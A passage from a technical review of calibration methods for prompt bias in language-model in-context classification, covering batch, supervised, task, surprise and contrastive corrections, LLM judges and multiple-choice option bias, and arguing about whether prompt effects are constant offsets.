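If the offset is constant, the query's own contribution cancels and every query gets the same corrected score. The correction could then never work, and it would unbalance any condition that was balanced before. It did fail in 41 of the 45 collapsed conditions. But it upset the balance in only 5 of the 41 conditions that had not collapsed, whereas the additive model predicts that it would do so in all 41.

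Adding eight worked examples must therefore have moved different queries by different amounts. This is unsurprising, because a prompt without examples does not indicate that "strong" stands for a favourable review. The model has to learn this from the examples, which raises the scores of good reviews and lowers those of bad ones. Since the comparison is between eight examples and none, it does not show whether a smaller change, such as reordering the eight, would also affect queries unequally.

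### Restored balance and restored accuracy

Guo and Yuan interpret the 45 out of 45 as "the formal signature of query-independent bias", since one shared offset per condition was enough to restore balance. That reading is too strong, because centring makes balance almost automatic. Suppose a prompt added a different random amount between 2 and 8 to each query's score, and these amounts far outweighed the evidence in the queries. The scores would average about 5, and subtracting 5 would leave roughly half of them above zero. The condition would count as balanced, even though the offset varied widely and the labels were close to random.

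However, centring does not guarantee balance. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, asked Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B whether short extracts from computer logs were anomalous. Half of the extracts were anomalous. They counted a configuration of model, dataset and prompt style as degenerate if it labelled more than 85% or fewer than 15% of the extracts anomalous. Of 24 configurations, 11 were degenerate before batch calibration and 12 after it. A few extreme scores can leave the labels unbalanced after centring. If 90 extracts have log-odds of 1 and ten have $-20$, the average is $-1.1$, so the 90 still have positive log-odds after the average is subtracted.

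The accuracy figures are better evidence. Of the 36 conditions in which batch calibration also restored accuracy, 25 reached at least 89%, which random offsets could not produce. In these conditions the scores still contained most of their information about the queries, and one well-placed cut-off recovered it. A shared offset combined with a positive slope would also fit this result.

In the other nine conditions, the centred scores carried no information about the query. An offset alone cannot cause this, because adding a constant to informative scores doesn't change their order. For example, Llama-3's scores separated good film reviews from bad when the labels were "strong" and "weak", but not when they were "ancient" and "modern". The label words are part of the context, so the additive model predicts the same ranking of the reviews under both pairs. Changing the words either nearly eliminated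 the differences between the reviews' scores or scrambled their order.

Two follow-up tests by Guo and Yuan gave similar results. The first used three new word pairs, such as "new" and "old", in which both words have the same number of tokens. Of 405 conditions, 298 collapsed. Batch calibration rebalanced all 298 but raised accuracy, the more informative measure, to 70% or more in only 207. In the second, seven models sorted news into four topics, using 12 sets of label words. Batch calibration rebalanced 824 of the 894 collapsed conditions, and contextual calibration rebalanced 49. Centring is less certain to restore balance with four labels than with two.

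Guo and Yuan recommend using batch calibration to locate the bias rather than to correct it, because the method needs the whole test batch.

### Offsets that do not carry over

A correction would be more practical if people could measure it once and reuse it. *RBCorr* tested this by measuring the averages in one setting and subtracting them in another, changing only the dataset, the model or the prompt format each time. The prompt formats were the question alone, the question with a one-line instruction, and the question with an instruction and two worked examples.

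| What changed | Transfers tried | Successful | Average change in accuracy, all transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 200 (21.93%) | +1.3 points |
| Model | 1,008 | 105 (10.42%) | −0.1 points |
| Prompt format | 624 | 65 (10.42%) | 0.0 points |

As before, a borrowed correction succeeds only if it keeps at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias from the target's own correction. If the target's own correction adds 10 points of accuracy, a borrowed one that adds 7 fails even if it removes all of the bias. The averages in the last column don't depend on this threshold, and they are also poor. On average, corrections borrowed from another prompt format left accuracy unchanged and made the answers slightly less balanced.

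Failure across prompt formats is compatible with every version of the constant-offset hypothesis, since $b(C)$ can differ between contexts in any way. But these differences are a problem for systems that choose new worked examples for each query, usually the ones most similar to it. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, point out that most calibration methods apply one correction to all inputs, which is inadequate when every query has its own prompt. Even if each prompt's offset were constant, an average over a batch of queries would mix many different offsets. Measuring each offset separately would work in principle, but with 1,000 queries and 100 reference inputs per prompt it would take 100,000 extra runs. Tan and colleagues instead train a small network to predict the offset from how unexpected the model found each worked example's label.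 Their correction changes from query to query only because the examples do, so it is still an estimate of $b(C)$.

Some corrections of a different kind do carry over to new models and tasks. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, trained a small network on three models and ten tasks to estimate the probability that a model's answer is right. On four other models and eight other tasks, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 41% to 73%. The network performs statistical calibration, changing the model's confidence in its answer but never the answer, so it cannot correct a preference for one label. It also takes as input the model's successes and failures on the worked examples in each new prompt, so the same trained network recalculates the size of the correction every time.

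A correction's failure to transfer across datasets bears more directly on the four hypotheses, but it is weaker evidence against hypothesis 1, a single offset for any input, than it looks. *RBCorr* subtracts the average $\bar t + b(C)$, and $\bar t$, the average of the model's own evidence, can differ between datasets even when the correct answers are balanced. Suppose a prompt adds $-0.5$ on every question, and the model's own evidence averages $-0.3$ on arithmetic and $0.4$ on reading comprehension. The measured averages are then $-0.8$ and $-0.1$. Correcting each dataset with the other's average would leave both off by $0.7$, although the prompt's effect is identical in both.

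Comparing the gap between the datasets under several prompts would separate the two explanations. If the gap stayed at 0.7 under every prompt, the prompt's effect would be the same on both datasets, and the difference would come from the questions. If the gap changed, the prompt would be affecting the datasets differently, contrary to hypothesis 1. The transfer counts do not include this comparison. The answer makes little practical difference, because in either case one offset per prompt and dataset often recovers much of the accuracy lost to bias, but usually has to be measured again when the prompt or dataset changes.

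## Corrections that vary with the input

Batch calibration subtracts the same number from every score in a batch. Several later methods change different scores by different amounts, but their success doesn't necessarily show that prompt bias depends on the input. If the amount depends only on the worked examples supplied with each input, the bias could still be a constant offset for each prompt. A correction that depends on the model's score or the input's text is more than a constant offset, but it may be fixing errors that the model makes under every prompt.

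### Supervised calibration

Supervised calibration, by Gundem and colleagues, gives each label a slope and an intercept. If $m_c(x)$ is the model's log-odds for label $c$ against a reference label, the corrected log-odds are

$$L_c(x) = w_c\,m_c(x) + b_c$$

When the slope $w_c$ is 1, the correction is an ordinary offset. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of $-0.3$, the correction lowers a score of 3 by 1.8, to 1.2, but lowers a score of 1 by only 0.8, to 0.2.

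The method fits these numbers to labelled data from the prompt itself. Given four worked examples, it can put two in a shorter prompt and have the model score the other two. The pair can be chosen and ordered in 12 ways, which yields 24 scores with known labels, though they come from only four different texts. Logistic regression then finds the slopes and intercepts that make the known labels most probable.

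Supervised calibration uses two constraints to limit overfitting. One penalises corrected predictions that differ when the same text appears with different examples in the prompt. The other keeps the slope and intercept close to the values that leave the scores unchanged, and it is tighter when the model did well on the held-out examples. With two labels, it allows a negative slope only if the model got fewer than half of the held-out examples right. In an ablation, accuracy was 75.9% without correction, 72.9% with supervised calibration but neither constraint, and 78.8% with both constraints.

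To classify a new input, the method runs the model with many short prompts drawn from the worked examples, corrects each prediction and averages the results. With eight examples, classifying 256 test inputs this way took 43 to 260 seconds, depending on the number of short prompts, compared with about 11 seconds for the other methods.

Gundem and colleagues tested Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on nine datasets, with 4, 8 and 16 worked examples. The four-example runs left out two datasets that have more than four labels. Macro-F1 rose by an average of 11.1 points over no correction and 7.1 over batch calibration. Averaging their published accuracy figures the same way gives smaller gains of 5.3 and 3.4 points. On three datasets with the larger Llama-2-13B, macro-F1 rose by at most 1.8 points over no correction.

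Nearly all of the advantage over batch calibration came from datasets with three or more labels. These are macro-F1 scores with eight worked examples, averaged over the three models:

| Datasets | Uncorrected | Batch | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels (4 datasets) | 65.2 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| Three or more labels (5 datasets) | 49.6 | 49.2 | 65.2 |

One would expect this pattern if slopes mattered, since a positive slope cannot improve on the best offset when there are only two labels. But part of the gap exists because batch calibration made some predictions worse. When Llama-2 classified tweets by emotion, it scored 68.7 uncorrected, 33.6 after batch calibration and 66.8 after supervised calibration, so supervised calibration gained 33 points over batch calibration without improving on the original model.

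### Fixing the slope at 1

Unlike batch calibration, supervised calibration also uses labels and averages over short prompts, so its overall gains do not show that the slopes helped. Gundem and colleagues therefore ran a version with every slope fixed at 1, which can only learn offsets.

In a test of Mistral on a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, the full method did best, followed by the fixed-slope version and then the older methods. With eight examples, the full method had a macro-F1 of 66.9, and the best of the older methods had 48.3. Gundem and colleagues suggest that the fixed-slope version beat the older methods because its offset was better, but the averaging could also explain its lead.

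The full method's lead over the fixed-slope version is harder to interpret, because this dataset has only two labels. Suppose the best cut-off is at a log-odds of 4 and the model is overconfident. Logistic regression can fit a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of $-1$, which puts the cut-off at 4 and also tones down the confidence. With the slope stuck at 1, the regression has only the intercept with which to match both the labels and the confidence, and may settle on a different cut-off. Simply subtracting 4 would have produced the same labels as the free fit. A free slope can therefore raise accuracy by helping the regression find a better offset. (Slopes also affect how much each short prompt counts in the average.)

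The other test used SST-5, which contains film-review sentences labelled with one of five grades, from "very negative" to "very positive". With five labels, slopes that differ between labels can produce predictions that no set of offsets can. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then macro-F1, both in per cent, with eight worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch | Supervised, slope 1 | Supervised |
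|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 24.3 / 15.7 | 24.3 / 15.5 | 24.3 / 15.5 | 22.3 / 10.0 | 43.5 / 41.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 23.1 / 15.8 | 50.1 / 30.6 | 31.5 / 23.5 | not reported | 45.9 / 42.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.1 / 14.7 | 54.2 / 28.2 | 34.9 / 24.8 | not reported | 48.5 / 45.4 |

For Qwen2, the ablation seems decisive. Accuracy rose from 24% to 44% when the correction included slopes and fell slightly when it didn't. Gundem and colleagues conclude that only a method that can both shift and rescale the scores can correct a model this badly misaligned.

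However, the fixed-slope version did worse than no correction, even though offsets of zero would have left the predictions unchanged. It had therefore learned bad offsets, which is easy to do with eight sentences and five labels. The ablation shows that slopes helped when all the parameters were estimated from eight examples. Showing that no offsets would have worked would require a search for the best ones on a large labelled sample. Batch calibration, which averaged over 128 inputs, did not help Qwen2 either, so offsets may be inadequate here, but that is weaker evidence than such a search would provide.

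Contextual calibration, which only subtracts a constant offset for each label, more than doubled the other two models' accuracy on SST-5 and beat supervised calibration by 4 to 6 points. But its macro-F1 was much lower, so it must have done poorly on some grades. Which method did better depends on whether every grade should count equally.

### What a negative slope means

For Qwen2 on SST-5, the fitted slope for "negative" against "very negative" was $-0.19$ and the intercept was $-1.29$. Gundem and colleagues attribute the jump in accuracy to the negative slope, which reverses the model's ordering, but the fitted values seem more consistent with a less dramatic explanation.

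Suppose the model gives one sentence log-odds of 2 in favour of "negative" and another sentence log-odds of $-2$. The corrected values are $-1.67$ and $-0.91$, so the order has reversed, but the gap has shrunk from 4 to 0.76 and both sentences now lean towards "very negative". The corrected score favours "negative" only if the original log-odds are below $-6.8$, where the model assigned "very negative" about 900 times the probability of "negative". In practice, the corrected score nearly always favours "very negative" whatever the original score, so the correction is closer to discarding the model's score than to reversing it.

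A small negative slope could arise even if Qwen2's scores did not distinguish the two grades at all. If a score is unrelated to the right answer, the best slope is zero, and estimates from a few sentences will be negative about half the time. The figure of $-0.19$ is also an average over five sets of worked examples, so the individual slopes could differ in sign. A negative slope that held up on new labelled sentences, or an AUROC reliably below 0.5, would be evidence of a real reversal.

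Even a real reversal might not come from the prompt. The slope compares the model's scores with the correct labels, and the model might confuse these two grades in the same way under every prompt. Fitted slopes can therefore test the constant-offset hypothesis only when compared between prompts. If the slope were negative with one set of examples and positive with another, the prompt would be responsible, and the hypothesis would be false.

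### Task calibration

Task calibration, by Li and colleagues, computes a separate correction for each input from that input's text. It only works when the input has two parts, such as a premise and a hypothesis that may or may not follow from it. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) lists this requirement as a limitation, since most other methods work with any fixed set of labels.

Li and colleagues start from the observation that a model should need both parts to answer. Given only a premise or only a hypothesis, Mistral-7B-Instruct often failed to answer "not entailment". They call this *preference bias*. The method runs the model on the premise $x_p$ alone, on the hypothesis $x_h$ alone and on both together. If these runs give a label probabilities of $q_p$, $q_h$ and $q$ respectively, the label's score is

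$$q\,\log\frac{q^2}{q_p\,q_h}$$

and the label with the highest score wins.

Suppose the model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.70 for the full pair, 0.90 for the premise alone and 0.80 for the hypothesis alone. "Entailment" scores $0.70 \times \log(0.49/0.72) = -0.27$ and "not entailment" scores $0.30 \times \log(0.09/0.02) = 0.45$, so the answer changes to "not entailment". The probability of entailment is lower for the full pair than for either part alone, which counts as evidence against entailment under this method.

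The formula comes from mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. With two labels, it is close to a simple subtraction. The factor in front of the logarithm can change the answer only if the premise and the hypothesis give different probabilities on their own. Without that factor, the method subtracts the average of the two partial log-odds from the full log-odds. If the prompt adds the same $b(C)$ in all three runs, the result is

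$$\left[t(x)+b(C)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[t(x_p)+b(C)+t(x_h)+b(C)\right] = t(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[t(x_p)+t(x_h)\right]$$

The prompt's offset cancels, so task calibration removes a constant bias as well as the influence of each part of the input on its own. Either effect could raise accuracy.

Li and colleagues tested it on 13 datasets without worked examples. These are averages of their published scores, which are macro-F1 for the five datasets that ask whether a text supports a claim and accuracy for the rest. For the last column, they applied batch calibration to all three predictions before combining them.

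| Model | Uncorrected | Batch | Task | Batch, then task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 60.4 | 62.2 | 66.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 42.3 | 50.7 | 52.7 | 54.5 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 57.3 | 63.6 | 67.1 | 67.9 |

Task calibration outperformed the uncorrected model in all 39 combinations of model and dataset, and outperformed batch calibration in 32 of them. Batch calibration already removes a constant offset, so much of the gain over it probably comes from the part of the correction that differs between input pairs. For Llama-2, though, batch calibration accounts for most of the improvement over the uncorrected model.

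Some of the evidence for preference bias is also consistent with a constant offset. On SciTail, a set of science questions turned into entailment problems, over 90% of Mistral's wrong answers matched the answer it gave when shown only the hypothesis. A model that strongly favored "entailment" on every input would show the same agreement without relying on the hypothesis.

The method also introduces errors. On QNLI, which pairs sentences with questions, it fixed 61% of the pairs that Phi-3-mini had got wrong. Those fixes alone would have raised accuracy by nearly 17 points from 72.7%, but it rose by only 5.8 points, so the method must have spoiled about one in seven of the answers that were right before. The method also leaves some errors in place, particularly where the model answers correctly when given each part alone. For example, Phi-3-mini correctly answered "false" for one sentence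 and for its question separately, but wrongly answered "true" for the pair, and the correction didn't change that answer.

Li and colleagues adapted the method to single texts by adding a fixed hypothesis such as "the text expresses hate speech." Because the hypothesis is the same for every input, its half of the correction is constant, and only the half based on the text varies. On one set of hate-speech posts, Mistral's score rose from 55.2 to 70.9, compared with 56.2 after batch calibration.

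These results are good evidence that the most accurate correction depends on the text, but not that the prompt's effect depends on it, because Li and colleagues compared the methods within one prompt at a time. They tried five templates and measured accuracy for each one, not how much each pair's score changed between templates. Task calibration would help just as much if certain hypotheses affected the model's output too strongly under every prompt.

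### Offsets that follow the worked examples

When a system chooses new worked examples for each query, the context is a function of the input, $C(x)$, and the additive model becomes

$$s(x,C(x)) = t(x) + b(C(x))$$

Swapping prompts between queries would show whether an offset depends on the worked examples or on the input. Suppose one query's prompt has an offset of 1.5 and another's has an offset of $-0.5$. Under the additive model, swapping the prompts would also swap the offsets. If each query kept its original offset, the bias would depend on the input. A correction computed only from the worked examples is valid only if the offsets swap.

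Surprise calibration, by Tan and colleagues, is a correction that varies with the input. Just before the model reads each example's label in the prompt, it assigns that label a probability. The *surprise* is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the label is "positive" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the surprise is 1.61, compared with only 0.11 for a probability of 0.9.

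Tan and colleagues first checked that surprise predicts the offset. They added one example at a time to a fixed prompt and estimated the model's lean by batch calibration. More surprising examples pushed the lean further towards their own label, whether positive or negative. The lean also generally shifted away from the most recent label, the opposite of the recency bias Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3.

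The full method turns each example into a list of signed log-probabilities, one per label. A small recurrent network, which reads the lists in order, converts them into one adjustment $a_y$ per label:

$$\log P_{\text{corrected}}(y\mid x,C) = \log P_M(y\mid x,C) + a_y(C)$$

The network does not take the query as input, so all queries with the same examples get the same adjustment. Tan and colleagues trained the network on labelled queries and tested it on eight datasets, with three examples chosen for each query by word overlap. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

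| Model | Uncorrected | One batch average for all prompts | Separate batch average for each prompt | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74.11 | 76.51 | 75.96 | 78.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.42 | 78.83 | 78.82 | 80.96 |

Surprise calibration gained 4.59 points on the smaller model and 3.54 on the larger.

Using a separate average for each prompt worked no better than a single average for the larger model, and slightly worse for the smaller one. This is puzzling, because if each prompt has its own offset, measuring each one should work better. Results also varied a lot between datasets. With Qwen2.5-3B, separate averages raised accuracy on the entailment dataset MNLI from 66.8% to 79.1%, but lowered it on YouTube spam comments from 86.5% to 77.0%.

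A likely reason is that examples chosen for their similarity to the query are evidence about its label. If the three comments most similar to a new one are all spam, the new one is probably spam too. The prompt's bias towards "spam" is then partly justified, and subtracting all of it discards information. Surprise calibration learns from labelled queries, so it can keep the useful part of the bias. It reached 90.6% on the spam comments.

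This complicates the word "bias" but is consistent with a constant offset. An offset can be the same for every input that could go in a given prompt and still carry information about the one the system put there. The gains from surprise calibration show that different sets of examples need different offsets, which every version of the constant-offset hypothesis allows.

### Changing the context around one input

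A correction can also compare an input with itself in a second context. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding*, kept the query and the sequence of example labels fixed but replaced each example's text with one from a different class. The scrambled prompt $C^-$ therefore pairs texts with wrong labels. Their method adds the difference between the two scores to the original score. Under the additive model, the result is

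$$s(x,C) + \left[s(x,C) - s(x,C^-)\right] = t(x) + 2b(C) - b(C^-)$$

This is still $t(x)$ plus a constant. If the offset depends only on the labels and their order, the two prompts have the same offset and the correction does nothing.

The method raised average accuracy over seven datasets by roughly 2 to 3 points on six models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. One explanation is that correctly paired examples help some inputs more than others, which would be a prompt-by-input interaction. The other is that the two prompts have different offsets, so the correction moves the cut-off. Much of the gain came from a two-label dataset of subjective and objective sentences, where Qwen2-1.5B went from 72.3% to 86.0%. A shift in the cut-off alone could have produced that increase. Checking whether $s(x,C) - s(x,C^-)$ varies from one query to the next would decide between the two explanations.

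Peng and colleagues also tried a contrast with a prompt that had no examples, and Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.0%. Under the additive model, this may be because the contrast doubles whatever bias the examples add. The query-conditional PMI that Guo and Yuan tested also uses a prompt without examples for its contrast.

*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar contrast for models that answer questions as a persona and drift towards benevolent answers. It keeps the question, removes the persona, and discounts the preference the model then shows. At a correction strength of about 0.5, the corrected answers match the distribution of human answers. The correction varies between questions because it includes the model's default answer to each one. It therefore targets a bias the model already has, not one that the persona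 prompt adds.

The most flexible correction in this group leaves the prompt unchanged and learns from human judgements. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects models that judge which of two answers a person would prefer. The correction depends on the judge's original confidence and on an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Two comparisons with the same confidence of 0.7 can therefore get different corrections, for example if one involves a much longer answer and the judge favours length. The method aims for *multicalibration*, which means that confidence matches the actual rate of human preference within many groups of inputs at once. On five datasets, it reduced mismatches of this kind and improved the judge's predictions. This shows that a judge's errors depend on more than its confidence, but the judge might make the same errors under any prompt.

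Multiple-choice questions provide a more direct test, because reordering the options doesn't change the question. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. They rotated the options so that each one appeared once at every letter, and measured the *flip rate*, the share of questions that got a different answer in at least one rotation.

If a model adds a fixed bonus to each letter, an option with text $o$ at letter $\ell$ scores $t(q,o) + b(\ell)$ on question $q$. Subtracting the right $b(\ell)$ would leave a score that doesn't depend on the order of the options, so no answer would flip when they were reordered. Ok and colleagues estimated one set of letter preferences for each model and benchmark from 5% of the questions and removed it from the rest. The answers that still flipped were spread more evenly across the letters, so the estimate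 had captured a real average preference, but the flip rate hardly changed.

The alternative they tested corrects each question separately. It runs the question with the options in their original order and in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities. With two options, this cancels any letter preference, even one specific to that question, because each option appears once at each letter. With more options, the cancellation is only partial. The method removed about a third of the flips, though in some cases the corrected answer was consistently the same wrong option.

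The contrast between the two methods is evidence that the bias depends on the input. If the bias were a constant preference for certain letters, removing it would not have left most of the flips in place. The dependence may still be small, because flips were concentrated in questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities, and a small change in log-odds is enough to change the answer to such questions.

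## Experiments that change the prompt and hold the inputs fixed

Most of the corrections above were tested by their accuracy under one prompt at a time. Accuracy reflects both the prompt's effect and errors the model would make under any prompt. To isolate the prompt's effect, an experimenter can score the same inputs under two prompts and compare how much each input's score changes.

### The double difference

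Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two contexts, $A$ and $B$. The double difference is

$$D = \left[s(x_1,B) - s(x_1,A)\right] - \left[s(x_2,B) - s(x_2,A)\right]$$

Each bracket is one input's movement, and the input's own contribution $t(x)$ cancels inside it. If the offset is constant, both movements equal $b(B) - b(A)$, so $D$ is zero for every pair of inputs. Anything left over comes from the interaction $g$. Here are two invented cases:

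| Case | Review | Log-odds in $A$ | Log-odds in $B$ | Movement | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 | |
| | 2 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Not additive | 1 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 | |
| | 2 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The average movement is 1.5 in both cases, so a study that reported only averages would miss the difference.

This test has to use log-odds rather than probabilities, but it doesn't require a neutral probe or the assumption that the evidence in a batch balances out.

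With many inputs and contexts, one can subtract from each score the average for its context and the average for its input, then add back the overall average. If the offset is constant, every residual is zero. If each context also has a slope $a(C)$, the residual is

$$\left(a(C) - \bar a\right)\left(t(x) - \bar t\right)$$

where the bars mark averages. Every context then shows the same pattern across inputs, only stretched, shrunk or reversed. Residuals with some other pattern would mean that two inputs with equal scores in one context can need different corrections in another.

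Some evidence suggests that such tables of scores have a simple structure. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables of logits for many prompts and many possible responses from a wide range of modern models. The tables had low approximate rank, which means that mixing a few patterns in different proportions reproduces almost the whole table. An additive table has rank at most two, but so does a table with slopes, and a table with a modest variety of other interactions would still have low rank. Their tables also pair prompts with responses rather than contexts with inputs. The result makes a very complicated $g$ less likely but doesn't suggest that $g$ is zero.

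### A judge that scores the same answers under four prompts

Ahmad and colleagues used nearly the right design. A video model answered questions from two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and Llama-3.1-8B judged 200 answers from each. The judge's prompt contained four worked examples, and the number with the verdict "Yes" varied from one to three. The answers were byte-identical across prompts, so any change in a verdict came from the judge's prompt.

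The table splits the accepted answers according to whether human annotators had accepted them, using the published error counts.

| Dataset | "Yes" verdicts in the prompt | Judge's acceptance rate (%) | Accepted, of those humans accepted | Accepted, of those humans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58.0 | 83 of 113 | 33 of 87 |
| | 2 of 4, set A | 55.5 | 71 of 113 | 40 of 87 |
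| | 2 of 4, set B | 55.0 | 77 of 113 | 33 of 87 |
| | 3 of 4 | 86.0 | 106 of 113 | 66 of 87 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64.0 | 97 of 127 | 31 of 73 |
| | 2 of 4, set A | 61.5 | 88 of 127 | 35 of 73 |
| | 2 of 4, set B | 66.0 | 100 of 127 | 32 of 73 |
| | 3 of 4 | 83.0 | 114 of 127 | 52 of 73 |

With three "Yes" verdicts, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human rate on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. With one "Yes" verdict, the judge's rate stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate on both datasets. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards "Yes", so that extra "Yes" verdicts amplify that bias while extra "No" verdicts mostly fail to cancel it.

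Each skew was tested with only one set of examples, but Ahmad and colleagues doubt that the different mix of question types in the "Yes" set explains the jump, because the judge's acceptance rate differed by only about 9 points between types. In separate runs with a single worked verdict, a "Yes" produced acceptance rates 5.1 and 7.4 points higher than a "No". These runs support the direction of the effect but not the size measured with four examples.

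Constant offsets of equal size and opposite sign can change the acceptance rate in only one direction, so a one-sided response isn't evidence against a constant offset. Suppose that under a balanced prompt ten answers have log-odds of −3, −2.8, −0.5, −0.4, −0.3, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, and the judge accepts the five above zero. A prompt that adds 1 to every score raises acceptance to eight. A prompt that subtracts 1 changes no verdicts, because the lowest accepted answer still scores 1. The asymmetry comes from the cluster of answers slightly below the cut-off and the gap above it, and doesn't require saturation.

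The acceptance rate doesn't establish a constant offset either. In the same example, a prompt that added 0.6 to the three borderline answers and nothing to the others would also raise acceptance from five to eight.

The error counts are more informative than the acceptance rates. On NExT-QA, switching from the prompt with one "Yes" verdict to balanced set A made the judge accept 7 more of the answers that humans had rejected and 12 fewer of those that humans had accepted. So at least 7 verdicts changed from "No" to "Yes" and at least 12 changed from "Yes" to "No". A constant offset can't cause both changes, because it moves every score in the same direction. Adding a positive slope doesn't make both possible, because it also only moves the cut-off. On MSVD-QA, at least 4 verdicts changed in one direction and at least 9 in the other between the same two prompts.

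This argument uses the human verdicts only to sort the answers into two groups, so it holds even if some of those verdicts are wrong. Ahmad and colleagues counted unreadable verdicts as rejections, which could account for some of the reversals. Apart from that weakness, the counts are inconsistent with a constant offset for this judge. They don't show how large the interaction was, because small, unequal shifts in the scores can reverse many verdicts if the scores are close to zero.

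### The size of the interaction

The size of $D$ can be estimated from the log-odds that Laubrock recorded for individual texts in the experiment that stated the share of AI-written texts. For two texts picked at random, the standard deviation of $D$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single text's movement, which is about 0.11 to 0.47 in the base models and up to about 4.4 after further training. The ideal movement is 2.77 for every text.

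These figures cover one added sentence, which contained no information about what AI-written texts are like. Labelled examples do, and they can change the order of the scores. Laubrock also placed up to 16 labelled texts before each text to be judged. On short chat messages, this reliably improved the ranking of AI texts above human ones in 8 of 11 model conditions, although giving only two examples hardly helped. For the base version of Gemma 3 4B, the improvement was equivalent to raising the AUROC from about 0.44 to 0.63. A constant offset would have left the AUROC unchanged, so the examples must have shifted the scores of some texts more than others.

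*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) supports the same conclusion with a task that the models could not have learned in training. The models had to identify which of two people had written each message, using messages from the researchers' private correspondence. With labelled examples in the prompt, LLaMA-2 models did significantly better than chance. Adding the same amount to every message's score could not have achieved this, so the examples must have shifted the scores of one person's messages relative to the other's.

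Kossen and colleagues also replaced the labels of the worked examples with random ones. For film reviews, this lowered the average log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the correct label by 0.51, which is like multiplying the probability by 0.6. Falcon models' predictions also became less certain. A slope below 1 would have this effect, since it pulls all the log-odds towards zero. But these are averages over 500 sets of examples, and offsets that varied more from set to set could also make the average prediction less certain. Scores for individual reviews would distinguish the two explanations.

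Instructions may have a more uniform effect than worked examples. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) held users' requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They tested 13 models with eight families of system prompt, which set priorities such as refusing unsafe requests or answering directly, and counted how often the models refused safe and unsafe requests. They used these counts to calculate the criterion (how readily a model refuses) and discriminability (how well its refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones).

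The prompt family had a larger effect on the criterion (partial eta squared of 0.286) than on discriminability (0.080). Partial eta squared is the share of the variance that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusal than when it stressed answering. They included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so these are some of the few results on recent large models, but the commercial models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the open ones.

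A constant offset would produce a large effect on the criterion, but we can't tell from the refusal counts whether each request moved by the same amount. The smaller effect on discriminability isn't clear evidence of an interaction either, because the formula for discriminability assumes that the scores of safe and unsafe requests are equally spread out. If they aren't, moving the cut-off changes the calculated discriminability even when every request moves by the same amount.

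### Models that fit prompt and item effects together

Another approach is to fit a statistical model with one number for each prompt and one for each item, then examine what it fails to explain. Several such models exist, but most describe whether an answer is correct rather than which label the language model favours.

PromptEval, from Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, is the closest in form to the constant-offset hypothesis. In its basic version, the probability that prompt $i$ leads to a correct answer on item $j$ is

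$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the quality of the prompt and $\beta_j$ the difficulty of the item. The log-odds of a correct answer are then $\theta_i - \beta_j$, with no interaction. PromptEval uses this to predict results that nobody has run. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, it accurately estimated how performance varied across 100 prompt templates at the cost of running two.

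This success doesn't support a constant offset in label scores, because such an offset would affect correctness differently on different questions. If a prompt adds 1 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1 where "yes" is right and fall by 1 where "no" is right. Conversely, a prompt that raised the log-odds of a correct answer equally on every question would raise the log-odds of "yes" where "yes" is right and lower them where "no" is right. PromptEval can also estimate a template's average accuracy well despite large errors on individual questions, provided those errors mostly cancel out.

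A similar problem affects the model that Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) propose in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They used up to 128 worked examples to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer as a given persona, such as a narcissist, while also steering its internal activations. In their model, the log-odds of a persona-matching answer are the sum of a term that steering changes and a term that grows with the number of examples. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities. However, both terms describe ways of influencing the language model, and neither represents the question it is asked. "Yes" was the matching answer to half the questions, so a constant push towards "yes" would also largely cancel out in the average across questions.

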